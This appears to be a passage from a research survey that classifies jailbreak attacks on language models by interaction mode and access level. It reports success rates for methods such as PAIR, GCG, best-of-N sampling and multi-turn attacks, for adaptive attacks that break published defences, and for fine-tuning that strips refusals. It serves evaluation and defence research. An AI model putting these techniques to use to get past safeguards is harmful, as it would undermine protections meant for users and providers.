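Zhou and colleagues divide iterative attacks by where the feedback comes from. Some, such as PAIR, use the target's written answers, while others use information from inside the model, such as gradients or token probabilities.

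Anyone who can use the service can see its written answers, but these may give an attacker little guidance. A model can give the same stock refusal to two prompts even if one of them came much closer to working. If a filter cuts the answer off, the attacker may have no text to learn from. A person or another model also has to interpret each answer, which adds work to each round.

Internal feedback can show progress that the text hides. Suppose a revision raises the probability of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in a thousand. The attacker would almost certainly see a refusal both times, but the loss would fall by half, from 13.8 to 6.9, and the search would know to keep the revision. (How much an answer can tell the attacker is the subject of a later section.)

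The main limit on internal feedback is that the provider controls it. Two earlier attacks relied on a setting in OpenAI's interface that let users shift the log-probabilities it returned, and they stopped working when OpenAI changed how the setting behaved. The remaining log-probabilities were noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with randomness set to zero, and still got varying values. With this noise, a search that keeps every apparent improvement will sometimes keep a change that scored better only by chance. The noise made their search less effective, but they still reached 96% success on that model.

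Anthropic did not return log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on Claude directly and instead used strings developed on GPT-4. These strings still worked on at least 96% of requests to four Claude models, but they failed on every request to Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

An attacker can see more than a model's text without having white-box access. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, count log-probabilities among the outputs a black-box attacker may observe, while Zhou and colleagues treat them as internal information and call the access gray-box.

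The reported query counts are dozens for PAIR and TAP, which are guided by text, thousands for random search and hundreds of thousands for GCG. These figures conflict with the view of Zhou and colleagues that internal signals make optimisation efficient, while text-guided attacks often need many rounds because their direction is vague. One likely reason is that the attacker model in PAIR and TAP has learned from a great deal of human writing how people rephrase requests, and can rewrite a whole prompt in one step, while GCG replaces one word fragment at a time. The number of queries therefore depends on both the quality of the proposed changes and the precision of the feedback. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they generally recommend methods that work directly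 on text.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Goldwasser and colleagues' adaptive forger chooses each message after seeing the signatures on earlier ones. Every iterative attack is adaptive in that sense. Research on defences often uses the word differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues, following earlier work on image classifiers, define an adaptive attack as one designed to target a given defence. Under this definition, an attack is adaptive because of what the attacker knew when designing it, whether or not it then uses the target's answers.

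Either property can occur without the other:

| | Not designed for this defence | Designed for this defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the target's answers | A public template, sent once | A prompt written to exploit a known weakness, sent once |
| Revises prompts using the answers | PAIR with its usual settings | A search rebuilt around the defence |

One attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues sometimes had to be repeated but was not iterative, because they did not revise the prompt between tries. It exploited a feature that Anthropic offered and most other providers did not, and it reached 100% success on every Claude model they tested without any search. Claude 2.1 took up to 100 tries, and the automated judge was less reliable on that model, with about 20% false positives.

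The distinction affects how to interpret tests of defences. Chao and colleagues tested PAIR against SmoothLLM, a defence that makes randomly altered copies of each prompt, and its success rate on GPT-4 fell from 48% to 25%. They had found the prompts by attacking the undefended model, so the defended system's answers did not shape them. The test therefore measured how well finished prompts survive the defence, and a search run directly against the defended system might have succeeded more often.

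Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, assuming an attacker who knows the defence and can search against it. Attack success rates against most of them had originally been reported as near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it to that defence. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains models to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with a tuned one.

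Several things changed at once in that comparison, including the use of feedback, the knowledge of the design and the amount of computation. A test of another defence, MELON, comes closer to isolating the effect of knowing the design. MELON looks for planted instructions by running the model a second time with a different task and comparing its actions in the two runs. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and the implementation. The search usually succeeded without that knowledge, but having it eliminated about four-fifths of the failures.

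A good argument for testing under these conditions is that a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once its design leaks. Security researchers therefore normally assume that attackers know how a system works. Nasr and colleagues also set no tight limit on computation, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their figures don't show how much computation an ordinary attacker would need. When they tested separate detection models, they also gave the search the detector's confidence score, which a deployed service would have little reason to reveal.

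People still did better than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who had only limited information and feedback. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the search broke 69%. This compares the pooled efforts of many people with one algorithm, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the search.

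## Repeated tries, parallel searches and long conversations

An attacker can send many queries for one request without using the answers to improve any of them. This attack is neither one-shot, because the target gets more than one query per request, nor iterative, because no answer affects the wording of a later prompt. Each label specifies both the number of queries and whether feedback is used, and other combinations are common in practice.

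### Repeated sampling

In repeated sampling, also called best-of-N, the attacker sends the same prompt or random variants of it until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This can work because a model's answers are partly random. The attacker reads each answer only to decide whether to stop. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, distinguishes this use of feedback from the kind that goes into the next prompt. An attacker with no way to judge the answers would have the same success rate but use the whole budget every time.

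Suppose that each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 300 tries.

The formula holds for a single request but gives wrong results if *p* is an average over requests that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a tester's requests have *p* = 0.2 and half have *p* = 0.002. The average is 0.101, so one try per request succeeds 10.1% of the time. The table compares the true success rate with the rate the formula gives for that average.

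| Tries per request | True success rate | Formula with *p* = 0.101 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 45.6% | 65.5% |
| 100 | 59.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 93.2% | over 99.9% |

After 100 tries, the attacker has an answer to practically every easy request but only 18% of the hard ones. The average doesn't show this difference because the easy requests contribute almost all of it. Calculating the success rate after *k* tries from the average *p* can overstate it but never understate it. This is because (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the chance that every try fails, is a convex function of *p*, so its average over the requests can't be lower than its value at the average *p*.

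Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, looked for a better way to predict the effect of many tries from a few. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests still unanswered after *N* tries is then roughly proportional to *N* to the power −α. If every request had the same *p*, each further try would cut the unanswered share by a constant factor. Under the Beta assumption, it takes a tenfold increase in tries to do that. With α = 0.4, for example, about 40% of the unanswered requests remain after each tenfold increase, so an attacker who had failed on 40% of requests after 100 tries would still have failed on 16% after 1,000. A larger α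 means faster progress for the attacker. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimates *p* separately for each request and puts each estimate into the formula, had an average error of 12.04 points.

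The simpler method never overestimated success and usually underestimated it, which is the opposite of the error in the table above. The underestimates come from hard requests. A request with *p* = 0.002 has an 82% chance of producing no success in 100 tries. The tester would then estimate its *p* as zero and predict that it will never succeed, although 1,000 tries would have an 86% chance of producing at least one success.

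Success at one try also doesn't settle which of two attacks is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes did better on the first try than random changes to the letters of a prompt. By the fifteenth try, the random changes had overtaken it. (A later section compares repeated sampling with other methods at equal cost.)

These predictions apply only to the combination of requests, attack, target and judge that the tester measured, and both targets were fairly weak models by current standards. They also assume that the tries stay independent, which would no longer be true if an operator suspended accounts after fifty refusals. The judge's mistakes accumulate too, since every try is judged separately. After 1,000 tries of random letter changes against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 97.55% according to one judge and 87.99% according to the other.

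### Parallel attacks

For repeated sampling, Feng and colleagues treat *N* tries at once as equivalent to *N* tries in a row. The chance of at least one success is the same, but someone who sends the tries one at a time can stop after the first success and may need fewer. With *p* = 0.2, the first success takes five tries on average. Sending 100 tries together uses all 100 but gets the result sooner.

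Zhou and colleagues treat parallel attacks as a third class, next to one-shot and iterative ones. They define a parallel attack as one in which several independent agents attack the target at the same time, each exploring a different part of the space of possible prompts. They expect such attacks to be fast and to cover many kinds of weakness, since one agent that gets stuck doesn't hold up the others. They also expect them to use a lot of computing power, run into rate limits and carry a greater risk that the provider notices a burst of queries from one source.

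Most of these properties come from the number and timing of the queries, and the rest from the agents' different starting points. None of them depends on what an agent learns from the answers, so a parallel attack can be iterative or not. Zhou and colleagues' table labels seven of the 43 methods parallel, and four of those seven are also iterative.

PAIR, one of the four, runs 30 lines of refinement in parallel. Each line would yield just as much information from the target if they ran one after another, so "parallel" is better understood as a schedule than as a mode of interaction.

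Mixing the two leads to inconsistent labels. The survey labels AdvPrompter with ten tries as iterative and AmpleGCG as parallel, although both draw many prompts from a trained generator. Under this report's definitions, both are repeated sampling.

The number of agents is less informative than the length of the longest chain in which each query depends on the one before. In PAIR's usual setup, that chain is three queries long, so no prompt uses more than two earlier answers, even though the attack may send 90 queries. A single chain of 90 queries could use 89 earlier answers, though PAIR did worse in very long chains. A large share of an iterative attack's successes may need no feedback. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reports that 247 of the 477 successes of a tree search against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step.

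Simultaneous searches can affect one another if they share results. TAP ranks the prompts from all branches together to choose which ones continue to the next round, so a good answer on one branch can end the search on another. An attacker could send all of a round's queries at once, but TAP doesn't fit the survey's definition of a parallel attack because its branches aren't independent.

### Scripts and responsive conversations

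So far, every query could have opened a new conversation. Within a conversation, the target also has its own earlier answers as input. Its answer at turn *t* is a sample from

*P*(· | *x′*₁, *y*₁, …, *x′*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x′*ₜ),

where the *x′* are the attacker's messages and the *y* are the target's answers. The calls in a conversation can therefore depend on each other in two ways. The attacker may use the earlier answers to write the next message, and the earlier messages and answers affect the target's next answer whether or not the attacker has read them. The formula for repeated tries doesn't apply to the turns of one conversation, because they aren't independent. It can apply to whole conversations, if the attacker holds *k* separate ones.

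In a fixed script, a kind of static attack, the attacker writes every message before the conversation starts and so uses no feedback. A responsive attacker writes each message after reading the model's previous answer. Both are multi-turn attacks, but only the responsive one is iterative.

Many published methods fall between the two. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) breaks five multi-turn attacks down into their components. Two of them, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write their messages during the conversation. The other three, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door, plan their messages in advance but can reword one if the target's answer is unsatisfactory, so they also use feedback. Classifying a planned attack therefore requires knowing whether anything the target returns can change the plan.

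The term "single-turn" is also ambiguous. Luo and Han use it for attacks that succeed in a single query. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists PAIR as single-turn because each of its queries opens a new conversation, so a single-turn attack in this sense may make dozens of calls to the target model. A conversation may also take more calls than it has turns, so Zhang and colleagues count turns and interactions separately. If the attacker may retry each of five turns up to three times, the conversation can take 20 calls.

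### Whether conversation adds anything beyond extra tries

Researchers often report that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts. This may be because the turns share a conversation, because the attacker makes more calls to the target model, or both. To separate these effects, a tester would have to give both kinds of attack the same number of calls, the same requests and the same judge, and few studies do all three.

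Zhang and colleagues measured how much multi-turn attacks depend on their budget. In one setting, each attack ran with its inventors' settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target per request. In the other, it was limited to ten interactions, with at most three retries per turn, and could not start over after failing. The figures show the percentage of 159 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, according to that attack's own judge.

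| Attack | GPT-4o, up to 50 | GPT-4o, at most 10 | GPT-5, up to 50 | GPT-5, at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 45.9 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 31.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 35.2 | 15.1 |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on both models, and Chain of Attack and X-Teaming lost over 40% of theirs on GPT-5. Much of these three methods' success therefore comes from being able to try again. The limited setting also ruled out restarts, so the smaller budget may not be the only reason for the drop. Crescendo's results hardly changed, and its slight improvement on GPT-4o, of eight requests, is probably due to chance.

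The choice of judge mattered even more for some attacks. With the larger budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree.

They also ran an experiment that amounts to repeated sampling of whole conversations. For each request, they ran Crescendo's message-writing method up to 15 times with the same overall strategy, relying on randomness to vary the conversations. For comparison, they ran X-Teaming's method, which follows a different strategy in each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and the two methods ended up about equally successful.

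All five methods in *MT-JailBench* use conversations, so the study can't show what a single prompt would have achieved with ten calls. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared single prompts with conversations more directly. They took 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model, merged the human turns of each into a single prompt using three formats, and sent both the prompts and the original conversations to four models. They report that the single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

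For that headline figure, Ha and colleagues ran each original conversation only once but took the best result from three tries, one in each of the three formats. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Target | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three formats | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 68.2–85.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5 | 83.2–88.6 | 95.5 |
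| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 59.2–63.1 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 86.8–88.8 | 95.9 |

When only one format was used at a time, the single prompts did better than the conversations in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. The threshold for success was also low, at a harmfulness score of 0.25 out of 1. If only answers with the full score count, the single prompts did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons.

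The merged prompts still did surprisingly well, given that merging removes all the intermediate answers. One reason may be that the conversations were recordings. The people who wrote the messages had been responding to a different model, and the replay sent those messages to the new target whatever it answered. The study therefore compares a fixed script with a single prompt, and a live attacker who could adapt to the new target might have done better than either. The merged prompts also contain what those people had learned in the original conversations, so sending one is a one-shot attack prepared with the help of another model's answers.

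Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful conversation is necessary. They removed messages from the beginning, sent the remaining ones unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new answers. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the full conversation had. In more than half of the two-turn conversations, the last message alone was enough. In 111 successful five-turn conversations, an average of 51% of the messages, or between two and three, were enough.

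This partly supports both sides. Many turns contribute nothing to the final answer, but a typical five-turn success still needed more than its last message, which suggests that shared context helped. Wei and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have needed the removed turns to find the later ones, including the message that worked. The target's new answers are partly random, so some shortened conversations may have passed by luck. If so, the share of turns needed is somewhat higher than half.

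He and colleagues got a similar figure by another method. They took successful conversations, removed one earlier turn at a time along with the target's answer to it, and had the target answer the final message again. The attack failed for 47.1% of the removed turns. Some of those failures would presumably have occurred even with nothing removed, because the target's answers vary randomly.

They also compared multi-turn methods with single-turn ones. Against the open model gpt-oss-20b, three single-turn methods succeeded on 2% to 5% of requests, depending on the method and the set of requests. ActorAttack, a multi-turn method, succeeded on 27% to 41%. These rates are for one attempt per request, but an attempt can include several calls to the target model, so extra calls may explain part of the gap. Other multi-turn methods did much worse on the same model. Crescendo, for example, succeeded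 on 7% to 11% of requests, so using several turns does not by itself produce a high success rate.

The result was reversed on another open model, Qwen2.5-7B. AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn method, succeeded on 69% to 74% of requests, more than any multi-turn method that didn't train an attacker model. The comparison by He and colleagues suggests that how much conversation helps an attack depends on the target model.

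*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks spread over several turns can succeed more often than single prompts, even without feedback from the target. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripts of two to six messages, all written before the conversation starts. Some kinds of request that models seemed to handle fairly safely in single-prompt tests succeeded much more often through these scripts. The scripts are fixed, so the gain can't come from adapting to the target's answers. It may come partly from selection, though, because new scripts entered the benchmark only after succeeding against a set of other models.

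Shared context can also work against the attacker. In He and colleagues' tests, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while those on gpt-oss-20b rarely did. Wei and colleagues gave failed X-Teaming attacks five more turns. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent commercial model, continuing in the same conversation raised the success rate from 13.8% to 22.0%, while continuing from a shortened version of the conversation's most promising part raised it to 33.9%. Part of the difference may again come from extra tries, because the attacker needs additional calls to the target to find out which messages can be removed.

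On this evidence, conversation probably helps against some models, but comparisons that don't fix the number of calls will usually exaggerate the benefit. The evidence that responding to the target helps is weaker than the evidence for shared context. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of methods that plan in advance, success fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo makes better use of the target's answers, but the methods also differ in the quality of their messages, and no test removed the feedback while keeping the writing the same.

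### Learning from one request to the next

An attacker can also learn from the target while sending only one query per request. Suppose an attacker has 200 requests and ten prompt templates. One template works on 60% of requests and the other nine on 5%, but the attacker doesn't know which one is best. If they choose a template at random each time, they can expect 21 answers. If they try each template on five different requests and use the most successful one for the remaining 150, they can expect about 88.

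This attack is hard to tell from a one-shot attack when each request is viewed separately, because the attacker never retries a request or rewords one that the target refused. But the target's answers to the first 50 queries shape the later prompts, and the definition of a one-shot attack rules out using such feedback. The whole series of 200 queries is therefore an iterative attack.

Cryptographers avoid this problem by counting signature requests across the whole attack on one key. Goldwasser and colleagues' adaptive forger asks for signatures on some messages to forge a signature on another, so the useful feedback always comes from other messages. The forger still counts as adaptive even if each message is signed only once.

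Several of the methods above learn in this way. Song and colleagues trained models to write their scripts, tested the scripts on five target models, and retrained the writers on those that worked. They removed each request from the pool once it had succeeded, so each new round applied lessons from some requests to others. For one pairing of writer and target, the success rate rose in every round and passed 50% within five rounds. AutoDAN-Turbo saves strategies and reuses them on later requests, which may account for some of its strong results.

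An attacker model can also be trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attempts. He and colleagues trained one against a target model, tested it on the same target, and reported ASR@1, the success rate with one attempt per request. The figure is correct for the test, but the attacker had already learned from many conversations with the target during training. A reader who takes "one attempt" to mean "one-shot" would wrongly think the attacker had no prior exposure to the target.

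In such cases, the average number of queries per request is a poor measure of the effort behind the attack, because later requests benefit from the work done in the learning phase, just as they benefit from the work of finding a reusable prompt. The success rate also depends on when the tester measures it. In the example with ten templates, the rate is 10.5% over the first 50 requests and about 55% over the rest.

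### What a description of an attack has to state

"One-shot" and "iterative" are useful summaries, but these cases show that a full description of an attack needs four facts: how many calls the attacker makes to the target, whether later prompts depend on earlier answers, whether the calls share a conversation, and what unit the tester counts over, such as one request or a series of requests. The table gives the first three for a single request, and its last column shows what changes if the unit is the whole series.

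| Attack | Target calls per request | Do later prompts depend on earlier answers? | Shared conversation? | Learning between requests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public template, sent once | 1 | No | No | No |
| Repeated sampling | Up to *k* | No, the answers only decide when to stop | No | No |
| PAIR | Up to 90 | Yes, within lines of up to three queries | No | No |
| Fixed script | One per turn | No | Yes | No |
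| Responsive conversation | One per turn, plus retries | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Template chosen from earlier results | 1 | Not within the request | No | Yes |

The number of calls should include refusals, retries and abandoned conversations. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts calls to the target separately from computation elsewhere because every call gives the operator a chance to notice the attack and intervene. Stating the length of the longest chain of queries that build on each other helps show how dependent the queries are, since an attack with 90 calls may have a longest chain of 90, three or one.

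*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends that reports of multi-turn attacks also state the maximum number of turns, whether the tester resets the conversation between trials, and whether success means one harmful answer or a completed harmful task. It does not compare published success rates for these attacks, because the studies differ in their requests, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules.

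The same attack can give different results depending on whether calls are counted per prompt, per request or per account. Ha and colleagues' best-of-three figure uses one call per prompt but three per request. The attacker with ten templates makes one call per request but 200 from the same account. An operator that looks for repeated versions of the same request would find none in those 200 calls, but one that counts refusals per account would find well over a hundred. The operator counting refusals would also see the refusal rate fall after the first 50 calls, from about nine in ten to less than half.

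## White-box, gray-box and black-box access set against interaction mode

The number of calls and the use of feedback don't specify how much of the model the attacker can see. Published attacks don't support the assumption that attackers who can look inside a model search for a prompt step by step, while those who can't must send a finished prompt. The assumption is also hard to test because authors disagree about what the levels of access mean.

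### Three levels, and several meanings of gray-box

*Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, defines gray-box access as falling between black-box and white-box access. A gray-box attacker has the inputs and outputs that a black-box attacker has, plus limited signals such as log-probabilities, but not the parameters, architecture and gradients that a white-box attacker has.

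Authors disagree about whether a white-box attacker may change the model or only read it. Xu and colleagues rule out fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the white-box attacker may see the training data, alter any component and fine-tune the model. This matters a great deal in practice because an attacker who can change the weights may be able to ask a harmful question outright, whereas one who can only read them still has to find a prompt that works.

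Gray-box has at least three meanings. Hong and colleagues use it for signals that the provider returns along with the answer, as does *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026), which applies it to commercial services that expose log-probabilities. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, use it for extra functions. By then developers could fine-tune GPT-4 on their own examples, let it call outside programs and have it search uploaded documents, each of which gave an attacker something that a plain text interface doesn't. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, similarly puts fine-tuning, document retrieval and backdoors under gray-box. The third meaning concerns knowledge of the defence. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (2024) calls a system robust in the gray-box sense if it withstands attackers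 who can't see its parameters or detection models. The paper treats robustness against attackers who know everything as an ideal rather than a practical goal.

An attacker may be able to fine-tune a model without seeing its log-probabilities, or see log-probabilities without knowing which filters the operator runs, so these are separate kinds of access.

Sources disagree on whether an attacker who sees log-probabilities has black-box access. In *TASO* (2025), a black-box attacker receives them for up to 20 possible next tokens, because OpenAI's interface returns that many. NIST also classifies score-based attacks on image classifiers as black-box, although the attacker sees the classifier's confidence. Yi and colleagues classify attacks based on such scores as white-box, while noting that the attacker may lack the rest of the white-box information. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn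 Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), the black-box attacker uses a chat window that hides probabilities. The paper treats API access as a separate, less restrictive setting because users may see probabilities and edit the model's earlier replies.

Other papers leave out the middle level. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) labels attacks only as black-box or white-box, as do Xu and colleagues. Hong and colleagues define gray-box but give their taxonomy only two main branches. They put attacks that change the sampling settings on the black-box branch but note that the access is gray-box.

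Papers differ widely in how they label the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues, which needs the target's log-probabilities but no gradients. Besides the surveys already mentioned, two experimental studies classify it: *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) and *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which later appeared under the name JailbreakRadar.

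| Work | Access level given to the random search |
|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | White-box, among gradient-based attacks |
| Zhou and colleagues | White-box and gray-box |
| Park and colleagues | Gray-box |
| Xu and colleagues | Black-box with a surrogate |
| Chu and colleagues | Black-box |

Most of these labels fit some version of the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it on open models, on GPT models and, with transferred strings, on Claude, so a single label for the attack has to describe one of these versions or combine them.

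A one-shot attacker can use only information available before the first query, such as the design of a filter or a copy of the weights. The target's log-probabilities arrive with its answer, so they can help only an iterative attacker, who can use them in the next query.

### The grid of access and mode

The grid below combines the three levels with one-shot attacks, repeated sampling and iterative attacks.

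| | One-shot | Repeated sampling | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | An open model, fine-tuned on the attacker's machine and then asked once | Generation Exploitation | GCG |
| Gray-box | GPT-4, fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface and then asked once | Sampling under altered settings, where the provider allows it | Random search guided by log-probabilities; Fun-tuning |
| Black-box | CipherChat, which applies a fixed rewriting rule | Best-of-N | PAIR, TAP |

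Every cell has an example, but some of the examples depend on a choice of definition.

In a white-box, one-shot attack, the attacker modifies the model's weights before sending any prompts. Yi and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used little compute to fine-tune Llama 2 and Mixtral until the models refused fewer than 1% of jailbreak prompts. An attacker can then send one query per request and doesn't need to learn from the answers.

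Pelrine and colleagues did much the same without having the weights. They uploaded training examples to OpenAI, which fine-tuned GPT-4 and let them use the result. They then asked the fine-tuned model 520 harmful questions. The original model gave answers with the highest harmfulness score to 0.8% of the questions. After fine-tuning on data with no openly harmful content, the model did so for 80.8% when each question included an addition prepared in advance. The original model consistently refused even with the addition. The fine-tuned model's figure was only 3.5% without the addition, so a tester who left it out would have thought the model almost harmless. OpenAI's filter did reject the harmful datasets in this experiment.

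Both examples stretch the word "jailbreak", because fine-tuning changes the model and barely changes the input. Yi and colleagues count fine-tuning as a jailbreak attack, and Xu and colleagues exclude it. If it is excluded, the white-box, one-shot cell contains only attackers who don't use their white-box access. For example, someone who types a public template once into a copy of Llama on a laptop could read every weight in the model, but the attack would work the same way without that access. An access level may therefore describe what the attacker *has* or what the attack *needs*. The tables by Xu and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues record what the attack needs.

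Researchers have little reason to design one-shot prompt attacks for white-box access. An attacker with the weights can try again on their own machine with few resources and no operator watching, so they give up a great deal by stopping after one attempt.

The contents of the gray-box, one-shot cell depend on how gray-box is defined. If it means that the attacker receives a signal with each answer, the cell has to be empty, because the signal arrives after the only prompt has been sent. If it means access to a fine-tuning interface, the GPT-4 experiment belongs there. If it means partial knowledge of the defences, the cell includes an attacker who knows which filter a service uses and writes a single prompt with that filter in mind.

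A fine-tuning interface can also support an iterative attack. Fun-tuning, which Zhou and colleagues classify as gray-box and iterative, uses data the interface returns to simulate log-probabilities, which guide a search for a prompt. Here the attacker uses the same function to get information about the model rather than to change it.

Generation Exploitation, in the top row, leaves the question unchanged and varies how the model samples its answer. Chu and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and counted a success if any of them worked. They classify the attack as white-box because their attacker controls the whole sampling procedure. However, some of that control is also available in what *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* calls a black-box chat interface, where human testers could choose among three settings for the model's randomness.

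### One attack, two systems

Suppose an attacker downloads the open model Vicuna and wants an answer from a closed commercial chatbot. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs GCG on Vicuna, using Vicuna's gradients to improve a string of text round by round.
2. The attacker adds the finished string to the request and sends it to the chatbot.
3. The chatbot answers, and the attacker stops whether or not the answer is useful.

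This attack is white-box and iterative toward Vicuna, but black-box and one-shot toward the chatbot, which played no part in the search and received one query. The attack therefore belongs in two opposite corners of the grid. Both descriptions are equally correct. Someone estimating the attacker's computing bill needs the one for Vicuna, while the chatbot's operator needs the other, because the operator has only one message to examine and no earlier failed attempts.

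Zhou and colleagues' two entries for AutoDAN follow this division, with white-box access for the iterative version and black-box access for the transferred one. They list GCG only once, as an iterative attack on open models. Xu and colleagues also list it once, as a white-box attack that needs feedback from the target. Readers could wrongly conclude from either table that GCG doesn't threaten closed chatbots, but its prompts can be sent to any chatbot, including closed ones.

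Using a surrogate doesn't make an attack one-shot toward the target. PAL, as Yi and colleagues describe it, optimises a string on a surrogate, sends the most promising candidates to the target, and lets the target's responses decide which one goes into the next round. The attacker may also retrain the surrogate to behave more like the target. PAL is white-box and iterative toward the surrogate and iterative toward the target too. (Xu and colleagues call its access black-box with a surrogate, and Zhou and colleagues call it gray-box.)

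Two systems that run on the same weights can respond differently to the same jailbreak. Park and colleagues developed jailbreaks against seven open models in their default state, then sent them unchanged to the same models with a different system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before the user's messages. The new instructions gave the model one of five personalities and had nothing to do with safety. For the random search against Llama 2, the success rate rose from 2% in the default state to 58% under one of the personalities. For AutoDAN against Llama 3.1, it fell from 54% to as little as 2%. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than in the default state.

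The attacks were iterative against the model in its default state, but the model with new instructions received them as finished prompts from elsewhere, much as a chatbot receives GCG strings. The same distinction applies when a company runs an open model behind its own filter. An attacker who has downloaded the model has white-box access to the weights but may have only black-box access to the filter, which may be what stops the attack.

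A description of an attack therefore needs to state which system each label applies to. For example, "white-box and iterative toward Vicuna, black-box and one-shot toward the chatbot" gives the attacker's access to each system and mode of interaction with it, which "white-box and iterative" alone does not. The description should also mention any differences in instructions or filters between the system the attacker practised on and the one under attack.

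### What two surveys' tables show

The comparison table by Xu and colleagues has separate columns for access and feedback, so the counts below show how often the two occur together.

| Access | Attacks | Need feedback from the target | Need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Black-box with a surrogate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Black-box without a surrogate | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 24 | 10 |

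All nine attacks that use internals or a surrogate need feedback, compared with 60% of the others. This is weaker evidence that access affects interaction mode than it appears, because the figure for the nine attacks is close to true by definition. They make up one of the survey's seven categories, which Xu and colleagues define as attacks that use exposed signals "to iteratively choose inputs". The survey also excludes fine-tuning, which removes the most obvious white-box attacks that need no feedback.

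A few entries would change under the definitions used here. The table marks best-of-N as needing iterative feedback, although the attacker uses the answers only to decide when to stop. Reclassifying it would leave 14 of the 25 black-box attacks needing feedback. AmpleGCG, one of the six white-box attacks, is a generator that, once trained, needs no feedback from the target.

Zhou and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern. They mark seven attacks as using white-box or gray-box information to steer the opening of the model's answer, and label all seven iterative, alone or with another mode. Of the other 36 methods, 18 have that label. Four of the seven attacks are also among the nine in the other table, so this isn't independent confirmation.

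Fifteen methods appear in both tables, so the modes that the two groups of experts assigned to them can be compared. The comparison excludes AmpleGCG because Zhou and colleagues label it parallel, which doesn't indicate whether it uses feedback. The tables agree on 11 of the remaining 14 methods, for example that PAIR, GPTFuzzer and GCG use feedback and that CipherChat, MultiJail and ArtPrompt don't. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.55 here, although a sample of 14 gives only a rough estimate.

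The three disagreements have different causes:

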